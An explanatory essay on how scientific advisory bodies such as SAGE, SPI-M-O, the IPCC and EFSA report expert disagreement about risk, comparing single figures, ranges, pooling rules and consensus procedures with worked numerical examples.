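# How advisory bodies should report expert disagreement about risk

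## The choice a panel faces when its experts disagree

Governments use advisory panels of scientists and other specialists to judge dangers that ministers and officials cannot assess themselves, such as a new virus, a rising sea or a damaged nuclear plant. Part of a panel's job is to estimate how likely a harm is, or how bad it would be. For common harms, like road deaths, the experts can count past cases and will mostly agree. For new or rare harms, they have to rely on judgement, and competent people who have read the same papers can give very different answers. The panel still has to advise the government, so it must choose how much of the disagreement to report.

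Suppose a virus is killing poultry and has infected a few farm workers. The health minister asks five experts how likely the virus is to start spreading efficiently from person to person within three years. They answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%. The highest answer is 400 times the lowest. The minister might pay for some extra surveillance if the probability were 0.1%, but she would probably order vaccine the same day if it were 40%.

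The numbers are invented, but in October 2005 researchers asked a group of public health experts almost the same question about the bird flu virus H5N1. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on why scientists are reluctant to share their doubts, reports that most of the experts answered around 10% and a minority went higher. The press covered H5N1 at length without printing that probability. Anyone who had guessed something like 70% had reason to think the experts alarmist when no pandemic came.

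### Four ways to report the same five answers

| Form | What the panel could publish |
|---|---|
| One figure | "We put the probability at 2%." |
| A range | "The probability is between 1% and 10%", or "our members' best guesses run from 0.1% to 40%." |
| Each expert's view | All five numbers, each with the expert's reasons |
| No number | "Efficient spread between people is unlikely, but we cannot rule it out." |

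The members can reach one figure by talking until they settle on a consensus statement, a text that the panel issues as its joint view whether or not every member holds it. Or the secretariat can use a stated rule to calculate a pooled estimate from the five answers. The choice of rule matters, since the median is 2% and the mean is almost 11%.

If a panel reports its experts' views separately, readers have to combine them themselves. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) quotes an example Barack Obama gave in a television documentary. Some of his intelligence officers thought there was a 30 or 40% chance that Osama bin Laden was in the compound they were watching, and others put it as high as 80 or 90%. After hearing everyone out, Obama told them that it was "basically 50–50".

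Panel members who leave out the numbers may still have numbers in mind, and those numbers may differ widely. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the founders of the profession, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 1:4 to 4:1, or from 20% to 80%. A panel that says "We cannot give a probability" also leaves it unclear whether its experts all agree that the risk is unknown or disagree about it. *Comparative effectiveness research*, an article on how ethics committees should judge the risks of clinical trials, distinguishes between these two cases.

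### The bodies concerned

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, advises the British government during national emergencies but does not make decisions or set policy. The government's emergency committee, COBR, activates it, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs it. SAGE has no standing membership, so its participants change with the subject, which was swine flu in 2009, volcanic ash in 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 and Covid-19 in 2020. It often has to answer within days, using whatever evidence exists.

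The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a standing body with member governments, and its work takes years. Its authors assess the published research and write long public reports. Member governments agree the outlines, and outside experts comment on the drafts. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the first round of comment on the physical-science volume of its seventh assessment for 10 August to 2 October 2026.

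Panels on artificial intelligence are newer. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report, in which independent experts review the risks of general-purpose AI. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Some of the harms these panels consider have no past cases to count.

### What a range promises, and what confidence means

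An uncertainty range is an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. The 0.1% to 40% in the example is only a spread of opinion, which runs from the panel's lowest best guess to its highest and carries no such probability. Without the fifth expert, the spread would have shrunk to 0.1% to 10%, though nobody would have known any more about the virus. Adding a sixth expert could widen the spread but never narrow it. The true value could also lie outside the spread, because all five experts could be wrong in the same direction.

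People can check an expert's uncertainty ranges against experience, but they have no equivalent test for a spread of opinion. If an expert gives 90% ranges for many quantities, about one true value in ten should fall outside them, and if many more do, she is overconfident. Probabilities for single events also have to be checked many at a time, because the absence of a pandemic refutes neither a forecast of 10% nor one of 70%. When American weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur is called calibration.

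Even a proper range covers only the uncertainties its makers included. Van der Bles and colleagues cite two surveys of violent deaths in the Iraq war. One estimated 601,027 deaths, with a 95% interval from 426,369 to 793,663, and the other 151,000, with a 95% range from 104,000 to 223,000. The two intervals do not overlap, so a reader who saw only one would not have known how far apart the researchers were.

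A panel also needs to separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good the evidence and agreement behind it are. Someone who has examined a coin can say "50% heads" on good evidence, but someone who says "50%" about an unfamiliar virus may only mean that he has no idea. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "about as likely as not" as a probability of 33 to 66% and forbids using it to express a lack of knowledge. Confidence has its own five-step scale, from "very low" to "very high", which readers should not interpret as probabilities.

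Under this scheme, "unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33%, so four of the five experts could sign a sentence containing that word, although the highest of their four answers is 100 times the lowest. If evidence is limited and agreement low, authors are supposed to report only that, without assigning a likelihood or a level of confidence. The IPCC's own authors have not found the scheme easy to use. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three IPCC special reports, records the criticism that the distinctions between the scheme's scales remain unclear.

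### Why the experts differ

A minister who gets five different answers from experts could pick one expert, combine all the answers, or wait for a consensus. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Disagreement*, Linnebo and Dellsén list those options and add another: find out where the disagreement comes from and respond to that. Disagreement can have several sources, and more data would remove only some of them.

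The simplest reason for disagreement is that the experts have different data. One may have seen laboratory results that the others have not, and circulating those results should resolve that part of the disagreement. Second-hand information can also mislead. The 2005 H5N1 survey also went to technology specialists, who gave higher probabilities than the health experts. The essay's most likely explanation is that the specialists noticed how worried the health experts were and inferred a high probability. But the health experts expected the disease to kill 15% of those infected, so even a 10% chance was enough to worry them.

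Experts with identical data may still use different models. Suppose two epidemiologists start with the same case counts, but one uses a model in which anyone can meet anyone, while the other uses a model in which most contacts occur within households. The first model produces a larger epidemic. Doubt about whether a model has the right form is called structural uncertainty, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate it. New data can settle the disagreement if the models differ about something observable soon, such as how many infections occur at home. For a pandemic that has not begun, or for the climate in 2100, those data may arrive after the government has had to act.

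Sometimes the experts are answering different questions. "Spread efficiently" could mean a short chain of infections or an epidemic across a city, and the expert at 40% may have had the short chain in mind. (The 2005 survey defined it as two or more generations of human cases.) *Risk Associated with the Release of Wolbachia-Infected Aedes aegypti Mosquitoes* describes an email survey in which experts scored the hazards of a scheme against dengue fever. Some respondents struggled with the definitions, a problem that more data about mosquitoes would not have solved, and the scores had very broad ranges and outliers. It helps to ask a question precise enough that everyone could say afterwards whether the event had happened, and to let the experts discuss the wording before anyone answers.

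Prior beliefs, the views that experts hold before they see the new evidence, are harder to deal with. Take two experts who agree about everything except the starting point: from the history of animal viruses, one begins at 0.1% and the other at 5%. Both then learn of a mutation that, they agree, is ten times as probable if the virus is going to spread between people as it is if it is not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, applies to the odds:

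new odds = old odds × 10

The first expert moves to 1% and the second to 34%. Another independent finding of the same strength takes them to 9% and 84%, so the gap in percentage points has grown with each finding. After four findings, they are at 91% and 99.8%. More data eventually removes this cause of disagreement, but if the event is rare, there may not be four such findings before the minister has to decide.

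Finally, experts differ over which error is worse, and may shade their estimates up if they dread missing a pandemic or down if they remember a costly false alarm. *Expert Disagreement (2017)*, an essay by a risk-communication consultant, describes this pattern among specialists on American health insurance, where those who cared most about people losing their cover also predicted the largest losses of cover and thought the promised savings were exaggerated.

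*A model of faulty and faultless disagreement* (Heesen, Rubin and colleagues, 2024) shows why experts may go on disagreeing however much data they have. In the model, two people see the same two streams of evidence about a policy, for example the ecological damage that wild horses do and the public's affection for them. In one simulation, the first stream supports the policy at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second at 0.2. Someone who weights them equally ends at 0.45, and someone who puts 90% of the weight on the first ends at 0.65. The threshold for approval was 0.5, so the two people gave opposite advice at the end of all hundred runs, though neither had misread the evidence. The model is about support for a policy, so it applies to a panel's probabilities only where members let their values influence them. A panel can ask its members to keep their values out of their probabilities,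 and leave the minister to judge how bad each kind of error would be when she sets her decision threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth taking.

Experts also disagree for less respectable reasons. *Why do scientists disagree?* includes incompetence and personal interest among them, and Linnebo and Dellsén add that outside parties can manufacture disagreement, for instance by selectively sharing industry-funded research. The main remedy for these problems is to choose the panel's members carefully.

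Discussion is not a reliable substitute for data. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts judged the disease risks to captive birds awaiting release into the wild, over two rounds of a structured procedure that includes discussion. Between the rounds, their disagreement grew on nine of the twenty quantities, shrank on seven and stayed the same on four. Seven experts are a small sample, but a panel that expects a second meeting to produce agreement should have another plan in case it doesn't.

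### Advice to ministers and publication to everyone

A panel may have two audiences, and it need not use the same form for both. The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) says that SAGE's advice to decision-makers should cover how many of the experts agree, where they differ and why. It also says that the person who represents SAGE before ministers should be able to explain the full range of its views. SAGE's public *About us* page, however, describes its advice as a "cross-disciplinary consensus view". The two are compatible if the consensus includes an account of what the members dispute, but this would not be clear to a reader of the web page.

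The guidance also favours publishing SAGE's papers and minutes, subject to exemptions for matters such as national security, but it has no rule on how the published version should present a disagreement. That may change, because officials promise a full review on the web page for the Cabinet Office's *Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) Guidance* (2024) after the relevant modules of the Covid-19 Inquiry end. The IPCC writes its reports for both governments and the public, so its authors have to decide how to present disagreement in the reports themselves. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise them to decide early where to describe a range of views and where to develop a collective one.

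A minister in a briefing can ask the expert who estimates the risk at 40% what she has seen that the others have not, and can ask the expert who estimates it at 0.1% what would change his mind. Readers of a published summary cannot ask, so the summary has to include the experts' reasons. The briefing and the summary also cannot differ too much, because if SAGE gives ministers five numbers and the public one, the minutes may later show both.

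## The case for one agreed figure

A panel that gives ministers and the public the same agreed answer does not have to explain a second version. After the swine flu pandemic of 2009, the UK's four health ministers asked Dame Deirdre Hine, a doctor, to review the response. Her report, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), recommended a process for giving ministers "a unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

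Hine had heard complaints about the Civil Contingencies Committee, where ministers coordinated the response. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser reported the views of SAGE, which relied heavily on mathematical modelling, and the Chief Medical Officer for England then gave a public health perspective. When the two differed, the committee had to sort out a dispute between modellers and epidemiologists. Hine thought this was an inappropriate use of the committee, which should have been working out practical measures. Under the government's own guide, the chief scientific adviser was already supposed to resolve conflicts among scientists so that ministers would have a "single source" of advice, but some of her interviewees worried that this had not always happened. Ministers in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also wanted to be sure that their own medical officers had examined the advice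 before it reached the committee.

A panel could follow Hine's recommendation without agreeing on a single number, for example by telling the minister that the probability is between 1% and 10%. Elsewhere in the review, she describes unified advice as leaving "space for dissent to be recorded", and says that advice can also legitimately present a variety of views, for instance when a choice is finely balanced.

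If the minister would order vaccine at any probability above 5%, she needs a single figure to compare with that threshold, and neither "unlikely" nor a list of five answers gives her one. Regulators in other fields already use numerical thresholds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. They add that numbers make it easier to find where experts disagree and to notice later that a forecast was wrong. A forecast that damage will increase tenfold is easier to refute than a forecast that it will increase "significantly".

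One figure also makes it harder for politicians to pick the expert they like. If the panel on the poultry virus publishes all five answers, a minister who does not want to pay for vaccine can quote the panel member who said 0.1%, and her opponents can quote the one who said 40%. If the panel publishes 2%, a minister who prefers 0.1% has to admit that she is rejecting its estimate. The protection is only partial, because she can still find a sympathetic scientist elsewhere. The *Opening Statement on Behalf of the Government Office of Science* to the Covid-19 public inquiry acknowledges that some scientists advised through the media and that decision-makers probably took account of them.

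### How SAGE's officials defended consensus

During the pandemic, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) issued its written advice as minutes that gave the group's consensus on each item. The inquiry asked whether this had hidden disagreements from ministers.

Officials replied first that there was no time for anything longer. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023), Stuart Wainwright, who directed GO-Science during the pandemic, says SAGE had hours to reach a consensus, whereas the IPCC can take months or years. GO-Science pointed out in its closing submissions that the chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer often went straight from SAGE to a COBR meeting.

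Wainwright's successor, Edward Hayden (2023), said in a witness statement that officials would need longer to draft and agree fuller SAGE minutes, especially if the minutes attributed remarks to individuals. Each department would then need specialists to turn the discussion into something usable, and the departments' versions might be inconsistent. He doubted that ministers would be any more likely to read the fuller minutes in an emergency.

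The other defence was that seeking agreement makes experts examine each other's estimates and keeps them working together. Graham Medley co-chaired SPI-M-O, the group of modellers that reported to SAGE. He told the inquiry that a member whose estimate was far from the rest had to explain it to the others. Often the member had used different data or assumptions. The group kept the estimate unless it found a reason to exclude it. GO-Science called this real-time peer review. Medley also thought that the need to agree on something held together a group of academics who normally compete for grants and publications. He said that if he had asked everyone to write down their own views, he would have received 20 bullet points.

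These are good practical arguments, but they come from the people who ran the system, and none of them tried the alternative and compared the results. Medley acknowledged that he was speaking "from my point of view, not from the people who need it". Hayden traced the consensus approach to Hine's recommendation, but Hine's review records that SPI-M-O was already sending SAGE consensus statements during the 2009 pandemic.

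SAGE's modellers often agreed on a range. They estimated R, the average number of people each infected person infects, because an epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. Several research groups submitted estimates each week. After a technical meeting to discuss which to leave out, the secretariat published a statistical combination of the rest. In September 2020 the best estimate for the UK was "between 1.2 and 1.5". Where no such calculation was possible, Medley said, the members agreed on how uncertain they were, in words they all accepted as "not to be wrong". SAGE's minutes also gave confidence levels for many statements. All this supports publishing one agreed message, but not necessarily one number.

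### Getting from five answers to one

The most familiar method is discussion. Wainwright explained that after each item at SAGE, the chair summed up what he took to be the consensus. People who disagreed said so, and the discussion continued until he could try another summary. This is quick, but it depends on people being willing to contradict the chair. The secretariat very rarely circulated the minutes for comment before issuing them, although participants occasionally asked for a correction afterwards.

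The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts exchange reasons without meeting, which is meant to remove the social pressure. A coordinator sends each expert the same question, collects their answers and reasons, and circulates an anonymous summary. The experts answer again after reading it. The coordinator repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing, and typically reports the median. Because the summaries are anonymous, a junior member can disagree with a famous one without knowing it, and nobody is embarrassed by changing an answer. But written summaries are a slow way to find out that two people have read the question differently.

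The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi procedure that lets the experts talk to each other. The panel on the poultry virus could use it as follows.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and the evidence alone, and privately writes down the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best guess, in that order. Thinking about the extremes first should make the experts less likely to fix on one number and then give too narrow a range around it.
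2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group all the answers under code names and asks what could explain the differences. The experts compare evidence and clear up the wording. They do not have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again in private.
4. **Aggregate.** The coordinator combines the second answers by a stated rule, usually a simple average.

Suppose the discussion reveals that the expert who answered 40% was counting short chains of infection, which the others had excluded, and in the second round she answers 5%. The mean falls from 10.6% to 3.6%. If the panel had averaged the first answers, it would have published a figure almost three times as high, only because she had interpreted the question differently.

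There are few past cases of cyberattacks that use AI to count, so Murray and colleagues follow the IDEA protocol in their method for estimating the damage. They ask the experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval, fit a probability distribution to each expert's answers, and draw many random samples from those distributions to estimate the total risk.

The IDEA protocol ends by calculating one figure from the experts' estimates, so it produces a figure even when they still disagree. This is useful because discussion may not bring the experts closer, as in the study of captive birds. However, the figure also depends on the rule used to combine the estimates.

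### The pooling rules

The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of experts:

(0.1 + 1 + 2 + 10 + 40) ÷ 5 = 10.6%

For the median, the coordinator puts the answers in order and takes the middle one, which is 2%.

The third common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds. The coordinator first turns each probability *p* into odds:

odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The five answers become 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.1111 and 0.6667. She then multiplies the odds together and takes the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of experts:

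pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/*n*)

The fifth root of the product is 0.0273. To turn that back into a probability, she divides it by one plus itself:

0.0273 ÷ 1.0273 = 2.7%

If the five experts had answered 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%, the choice of rule would hardly matter, because the mean and the median would both be 10% and the geometric mean would be 9.9%. The rules diverge when the answers differ by factors of ten or a hundred. The mean depends on differences in percentage points, and on that scale the gap between 0.1% and 1% is tiny next to the gap between 10% and 40%. The expert who answered 40% therefore contributes three quarters of the sum used to calculate the mean. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so a tenfold disagreement among the low answers counts for about as much as a tenfold disagreement among the high ones. The median is the middle answer, regardless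 of how far the others are from it.

Changing one answer at a time shows what each rule responds to.

| Rule | Original five answers | Highest answer rises from 40% to 80% | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.6% | 18.6% | 10.6% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% |

Someone who thinks that one of the five experts is right, but has no idea which, should use the mean. She gives each expert a one-in-five chance of being right, and the rules of probability then give 10.6%. Also, if the experts give separate probabilities for the virus first spreading in each of the three years, the means for the years add up to the mean for the whole period. The other two rules do not guarantee this.

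The median is attractive because one person cannot move it far by exaggerating, which matters if some members are tempted to do so. But one person with good reason to be alarmed cannot move it far either. The two experts with the highest estimates could both raise them to 90% and the panel would still report 2%.

The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all five experts learn of the mutation that multiplies everyone's odds by 10. The panel gets 21% whether it pools the old answers and then updates the result, or asks each expert to update and then pools. With the mean, the first method gives 54% and the second gives 33%, and it is hard to see why the order of the calculations should affect the probability of a pandemic. (The median is also consistent here, giving 17% either way.) The weakness of the geometric mean is its sensitivity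 to very small numbers. An expert relying on judgement can hardly tell 0.1% from 0.001%, yet answering 0.001% instead of 0.1% more than halves the pooled estimate. An answer of zero from one expert makes the pooled estimate zero, whatever the others think.

If a minister would order vaccine above 5%, the choice of rule determines whether she orders it, because the mean is above 5% and the other two results are below it. A single figure is supposed to stop politicians from picking the number that suits them, but a secretariat that chose the rule after seeing the experts' answers could do the same thing. The panel should therefore choose its rule before anyone answers, and publish it. These rules treat all the experts equally, but a panel can also give more weight to those with better track records.

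### What the agreed figure conceals

If the panel publishes the mean of the five answers, the figure will be close to only one member's answer. *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (John Beatty, 2006) examines why scientists would endorse a joint position that conceals their differences. Beatty studied a panel of geneticists in the United States in the 1950s that had to decide the maximum acceptable dose of radiation. The members valued both agreement and an accurate report of how far they disagreed, and they had to trade one against the other. Beatty found that worries about their credibility and authority influenced how they made this trade-off.

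*Masking Expert Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes two of the motives Beatty considers for hiding disagreement. One is paternalistic: experts may think it good for the public to hear one voice, as some parents think it good not to argue about child-rearing in front of their children. The other is self-protection, because experts who contradict each other in public may lead people to wonder whether any of them knows the answer. Beatty notes that experts with a good record could point to that instead, so the temptation to hide a dispute is greatest for those with a poor record or none. The post raises the question of whether the public may then infer that any panel that hides its disagreements lacks a good record.

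Beatty's study covers only one panel, so it can't show how often such motives operate. Still, it weakens the argument from authority, because the panels that gain most from appearing united may be the ones whose figures deserve the least trust. Experts are also least likely to have a track record on rare and new dangers.

Critics of SAGE made a more limited complaint. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on SPI-M-O, told the inquiry in writing that minority views did not always reach officials and ministers, and that reporting what was in effect the majority view may have given an impression of groupthink. The inquiry's lawyer asked Medley why, if some members thought R was 0.8 and others thought it was 1.2, the advice should not report both views with the reasons for each. A minister given only an agreed range that covered both numbers would not know that the experts were split, with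 some expecting the epidemic to shrink and others expecting it to grow.

Medley replied that he respected Woolhouse's view but had not seen the problem, and would have changed the system if he had. GO-Science argued that consensus did not require anyone to suppress dissent. Disagreement that survived colleagues' challenges affected the stated level of confidence. SAGE also published the detailed papers behind its advice, and departments could send observers to hear the debate. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, said recording every variant of opinion would not have been sensible.

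One sentence would have been enough to say that a panel had split in two, without listing every variant of opinion. Officials have a stronger case against long, attributed minutes, which would have taken time. A minister who must decide tonight will not read the underlying papers, so publishing them helps outside scientists more than it helps her.

Some philosophers have tried to keep the benefits of consensus without hiding disagreement. Beatty and Moore, in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), argue that a lack of unanimity is no reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity damages both their deliberation and its transparency. In their view, a conclusion's authority comes from the quality of the discussion behind it, and a minority that the others cannot dismiss improves that discussion. They recommend a consensus partly on the conclusion and partly on the procedure.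 Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, also values consensus reports, but she argues that scientists who lack a consensus should not publish the majority's view instead, because this can obscure the reasons and the lines of evidence. A median has the same defect, since a reported figure of 2% does not show that someone on the panel has a reason to think the answer is 40%.

### When the figure mixes facts with values

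Beatty's geneticists had another difficulty. A "maximum acceptable dose" depends on how much harm each dose does and how much harm is acceptable, and only the first is a question for geneticists in particular. *Scientific Expertise and Risk Aggregation* (2022) treats disagreements that remain after discussion as differences in one or both of these judgements, and argues that majority voting, which expert panels often use, has significant drawbacks.

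A vote can mix the two judgements. Suppose the minister asks her five experts whether to buy vaccine, and each says yes if their probability is above a personal threshold.

| Expert | Probability of efficient spread | Would buy above | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.05% | Yes |
| B | 1% | 0.5% | Yes |
| C | 2% | 5% | No |
| D | 10% | 20% | No |
| E | 40% | 30% | Yes |

The panel recommends the vaccine by three votes to two. Yet its median probability (2%) is below its median threshold (5%), and its mean probability (10.6%) is below its mean threshold (11.1%), so either average would favour not recommending it. Two of the three votes in favour came from the experts who thought the danger least likely but would act on almost any risk. The minister can't tell this from the result, and she might well have thought those two experts' thresholds far too low.

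Averaging the members' probabilities avoids the problem only if the members have not skewed their answers to suit their values. Nobody can identify a skewed answer from the average alone.

Defenders of a single figure can accept all this and use single figures only for questions of fact. GO-Science insisted on the same boundary in its submissions to the inquiry. In June 2020, for example, SAGE reported that standing one metre apart carried between two and ten times the risk of standing two metres apart. The government weighed that against the cost to businesses and reduced the recommended distance. Beatty's geneticists could not divide the work this way while their task was to name an acceptable dose. A panel with such a task can ask instead to estimate the harm at each of several doses and leave the government to choose among them.

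## The case for a range

SPI-M-O's modellers looked for a consensus every week, but they almost never tried to agree on a single number for R. SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement on COVID-19* (2020) of 30 September gave a range of 1.3 to 1.6 for R in the UK. Both ends are above 1, so ministers could be nearly sure that the epidemic was growing, but they could also see that the modellers did not know how fast. If R is 1.3, 100 infected people lead to about 370 new infections in the fifth generation of spread. If R is 1.6, they lead to about 1,050. The midpoint, 1.45, gives about 640. If a panel had published only the midpoint, hospitals would not have known how far from 640 the number might be.

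A range also lets experts agree on how serious a situation is while they disagree on the number. Two weeks earlier, SPI-M-O had put R between 1.1 and 1.4 and warned that poor data made it impossible to estimate R precisely, but it reported "complete consensus that the epidemic situation is very serious".

A single figure is most misleading when it falls near a threshold. In early June 2020, a model run by Public Health England and Cambridge gave a central estimate of 1.01 for R in North West England, with a 51% probability that R was above 1, so growth was barely more likely than decline. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, a position paper by epidemic modellers, recounts that the estimate became the justification for keeping schools closed in Greater Manchester, against the national policy of reopening, and calls this a decision guided by "a single, highly uncertain metric".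 Within days, SPI-M-O wrote that it did not think regional estimates of R were robust enough to inform regional policy, even when they combined several groups' results.

*A consensus of evidence*, Medley's account of chairing the group, gives another reason for showing the uncertainty. Advisers always feel pressure to show less of it, because that makes decisions easier. But politicians are responsible for deciding how much risk to accept, and advisers who narrow the range partly make that decision for them. Medley describes the group's task as being precise enough to be useful and broad enough to be accurate.

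### How SPI-M-O combined its models

In the first months of the pandemic, the modelling groups agreed on a range informally. From around May 2020, according to *Chapter 5* of the technical report that the UK's chief medical officers and their colleagues wrote for their successors, they used a statistical method. It needed at least three models and often used more than ten. Some groups fitted their models to deaths or hospital admissions and others to positive tests. The groups also made different assumptions about who meets whom.

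Maishman, Schaap and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t)*, set out the calculation.

1. Each group submits five values of R from its own model: the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The model gives a 5% chance that R is below the lowest of these and a 5% chance that it is above the highest.
2. The statisticians take the 50th percentile as the model's best estimate. They work out a standard error, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth if the model is sound:

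 standard error = the larger of (95th − 50th) and (50th − 5th), divided by 1.645

 The divisor is 1.645 because 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard errors of its centre. Using the larger gap errs towards too much uncertainty.
3. They check whether the percentiles are lopsided. If they are, the statisticians fit a skewed curve and take the estimate and standard error from that.
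4. They give every model the same weight.
5. They estimate how much the models differ beyond what their own standard errors would explain. This extra variance is τ² (tau squared).
6. They average the *k* estimates and calculate a 90% interval:

 variance of the average = sum of (standard error² + τ²) ÷ *k*²

 90% interval = average ± 1.645 × √(variance of the average)

The modellers then met to discuss and agree on the result. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a last step in which the officials rounded the lower end down and the upper end up to one decimal place, so that rounding could only widen the range.

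The equal weights are unusual. Statisticians who combine clinical trials normally give more weight to the more precise results, because a trial with a narrow interval has usually studied more patients. But a model's interval may be narrow because the model left something out. In one region that Maishman and colleagues use as an example, one model's 90% interval for R ran from 0.79 to 0.80 and another's from 0.44 to 1.14. Weighting by precision would have let the first model and a similar one largely determine the result, while the model with the wide interval would have contributed almost nothing.

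### Three models, four intervals

Suppose three models estimate R at 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, each with a standard error of 0.1. The average is 1.4 whichever method a panel uses, but the 95% interval around it depends on what the panel believes about the models.

| Method | What the panel has to believe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common value | The models are independent readings of one R and differ only by chance | 1.29 to 1.51 |
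| Random effects | Each model has its own bias, and the biases cancel out on average | 1.17 to 1.63 |
| Random effects, corrected for few models | The same, but three models are too few to show how large the biases are | 0.90 to 1.90 |
| Equal mixture | One of the three models is right, and nobody knows which | 1.02 to 1.78 |

To get the common-value interval, the panel divides 0.1 by the square root of 3, which gives a standard error of 0.058 for the average, and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average. This assumes that the models differ only by chance, which looks doubtful here. If it were true, three such models would disagree this much only about 2% of the time.

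SPI-M-O used the random-effects method. The variance of the three estimates is 0.04, and the models' own errors account for 0.01 of that, so τ² is 0.03. The average has a variance of (0.01 + 0.03) ÷ 3 and a standard error of 0.115. SPI-M-O published 90% intervals, so it would have calculated 1.21 to 1.59, rounded outwards, and published "1.2 to 1.6".

This calculation treats τ² as known, although the panel has estimated it from only three numbers. The usual correction replaces 1.96 with 4.30, which widens the interval to include values below 1. The panel could therefore conclude from the same three models either that the epidemic is growing or that it may not be, depending on a technical choice that few ministers would think to ask about. Maishman and colleagues tried both methods on up to 12 models per region and found almost no difference. Manley and colleagues concluded that the combined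 figure was robust with more than five models, but SPI-M-O's minimum was three.

The equal mixture makes a different claim. The panel gives each model a one-in-three chance of being right and keeps that model's own error as well. The variance is 0.01 plus 0.027 for the distance between the models, and treating the result as a normal distribution gives 1.02 to 1.78. (The exact answer is slightly narrower, at 1.06 to 1.74.)

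The choice between random effects and a mixture matters more as groups join the panel. With twelve models that disagreed just as much as these three, the random-effects interval would shrink to 1.29 to 1.51, while the mixture would hardly change. The narrower interval is justified if each new model's error is unrelated to the others, but not if the models share a flaw, such as relying on the same unreliable test results. Maishman and colleagues acknowledge that some of SPI-M-O's models used similar data. They reran the calculation with the models grouped by data source, and no result changed by more than 0.01. This check addresses shared data, but not an assumption that every group had made.

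A panel that publishes a range such as "1.2 to 1.6" should say what the range describes. SPI-M-O labelled its ranges as 90% confidence intervals in its tables. A careful reader could learn from the method that they described an average of models, but most readers probably thought they described the virus.

### Ranges at the IPCC and the European Food Safety Authority

SPI-M-O had several models that estimated the same number. Other panels have to cover many kinds of evidence, some of it not based on any model, and have developed standard terms for describing it.

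The IPCC uses the likelihood terms that Mastrandrea and colleagues set out in 2010. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, adopted a similar list in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018).

| Term | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (EFSA: almost certain) | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | 95–99% |
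| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | 1–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (EFSA: almost impossible) | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The IPCC's probability categories overlap, so an IPCC author who thinks a claim is 97% probable can still call it "likely". EFSA's categories do not overlap, and its "likely" excludes 97%.

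Authors using the IPCC's separate confidence scale rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a confidence level. An author can be highly confident in a wide range, because good evidence may show that the answer lies between two distant values.

The IPCC has done this for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 2013 its authors gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with high confidence. They declined to give a best estimate, because different lines of evidence pointed to different values. In 2021, with better evidence, they gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. In the 2013 report, a single figure would have implied an agreement that did not exist. Saying nothing would have thrown away a good deal of knowledge, since the authors were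 also able to say that a value below 1°C was extremely unlikely. (For processes they understand much less well, such as the collapse of ice sheets, IPCC authors have sometimes given no likelihood at all.)

EFSA asks its panels to use numbers more than the IPCC does. A panel first lists everything that makes its conclusion uncertain, from small samples to doubts about a model. It then estimates the combined effect of as many of these as it can, using expert judgement where it has no data, and expresses the result as a probability or a range. It may use a term from the table or any other range that fits, such as "more than 50%". It has to describe anything it could not include in words next to the number. If it cannot give any probability, it reports the question as inconclusive, which under the guidance is equivalent to a range of 0 to 100%.

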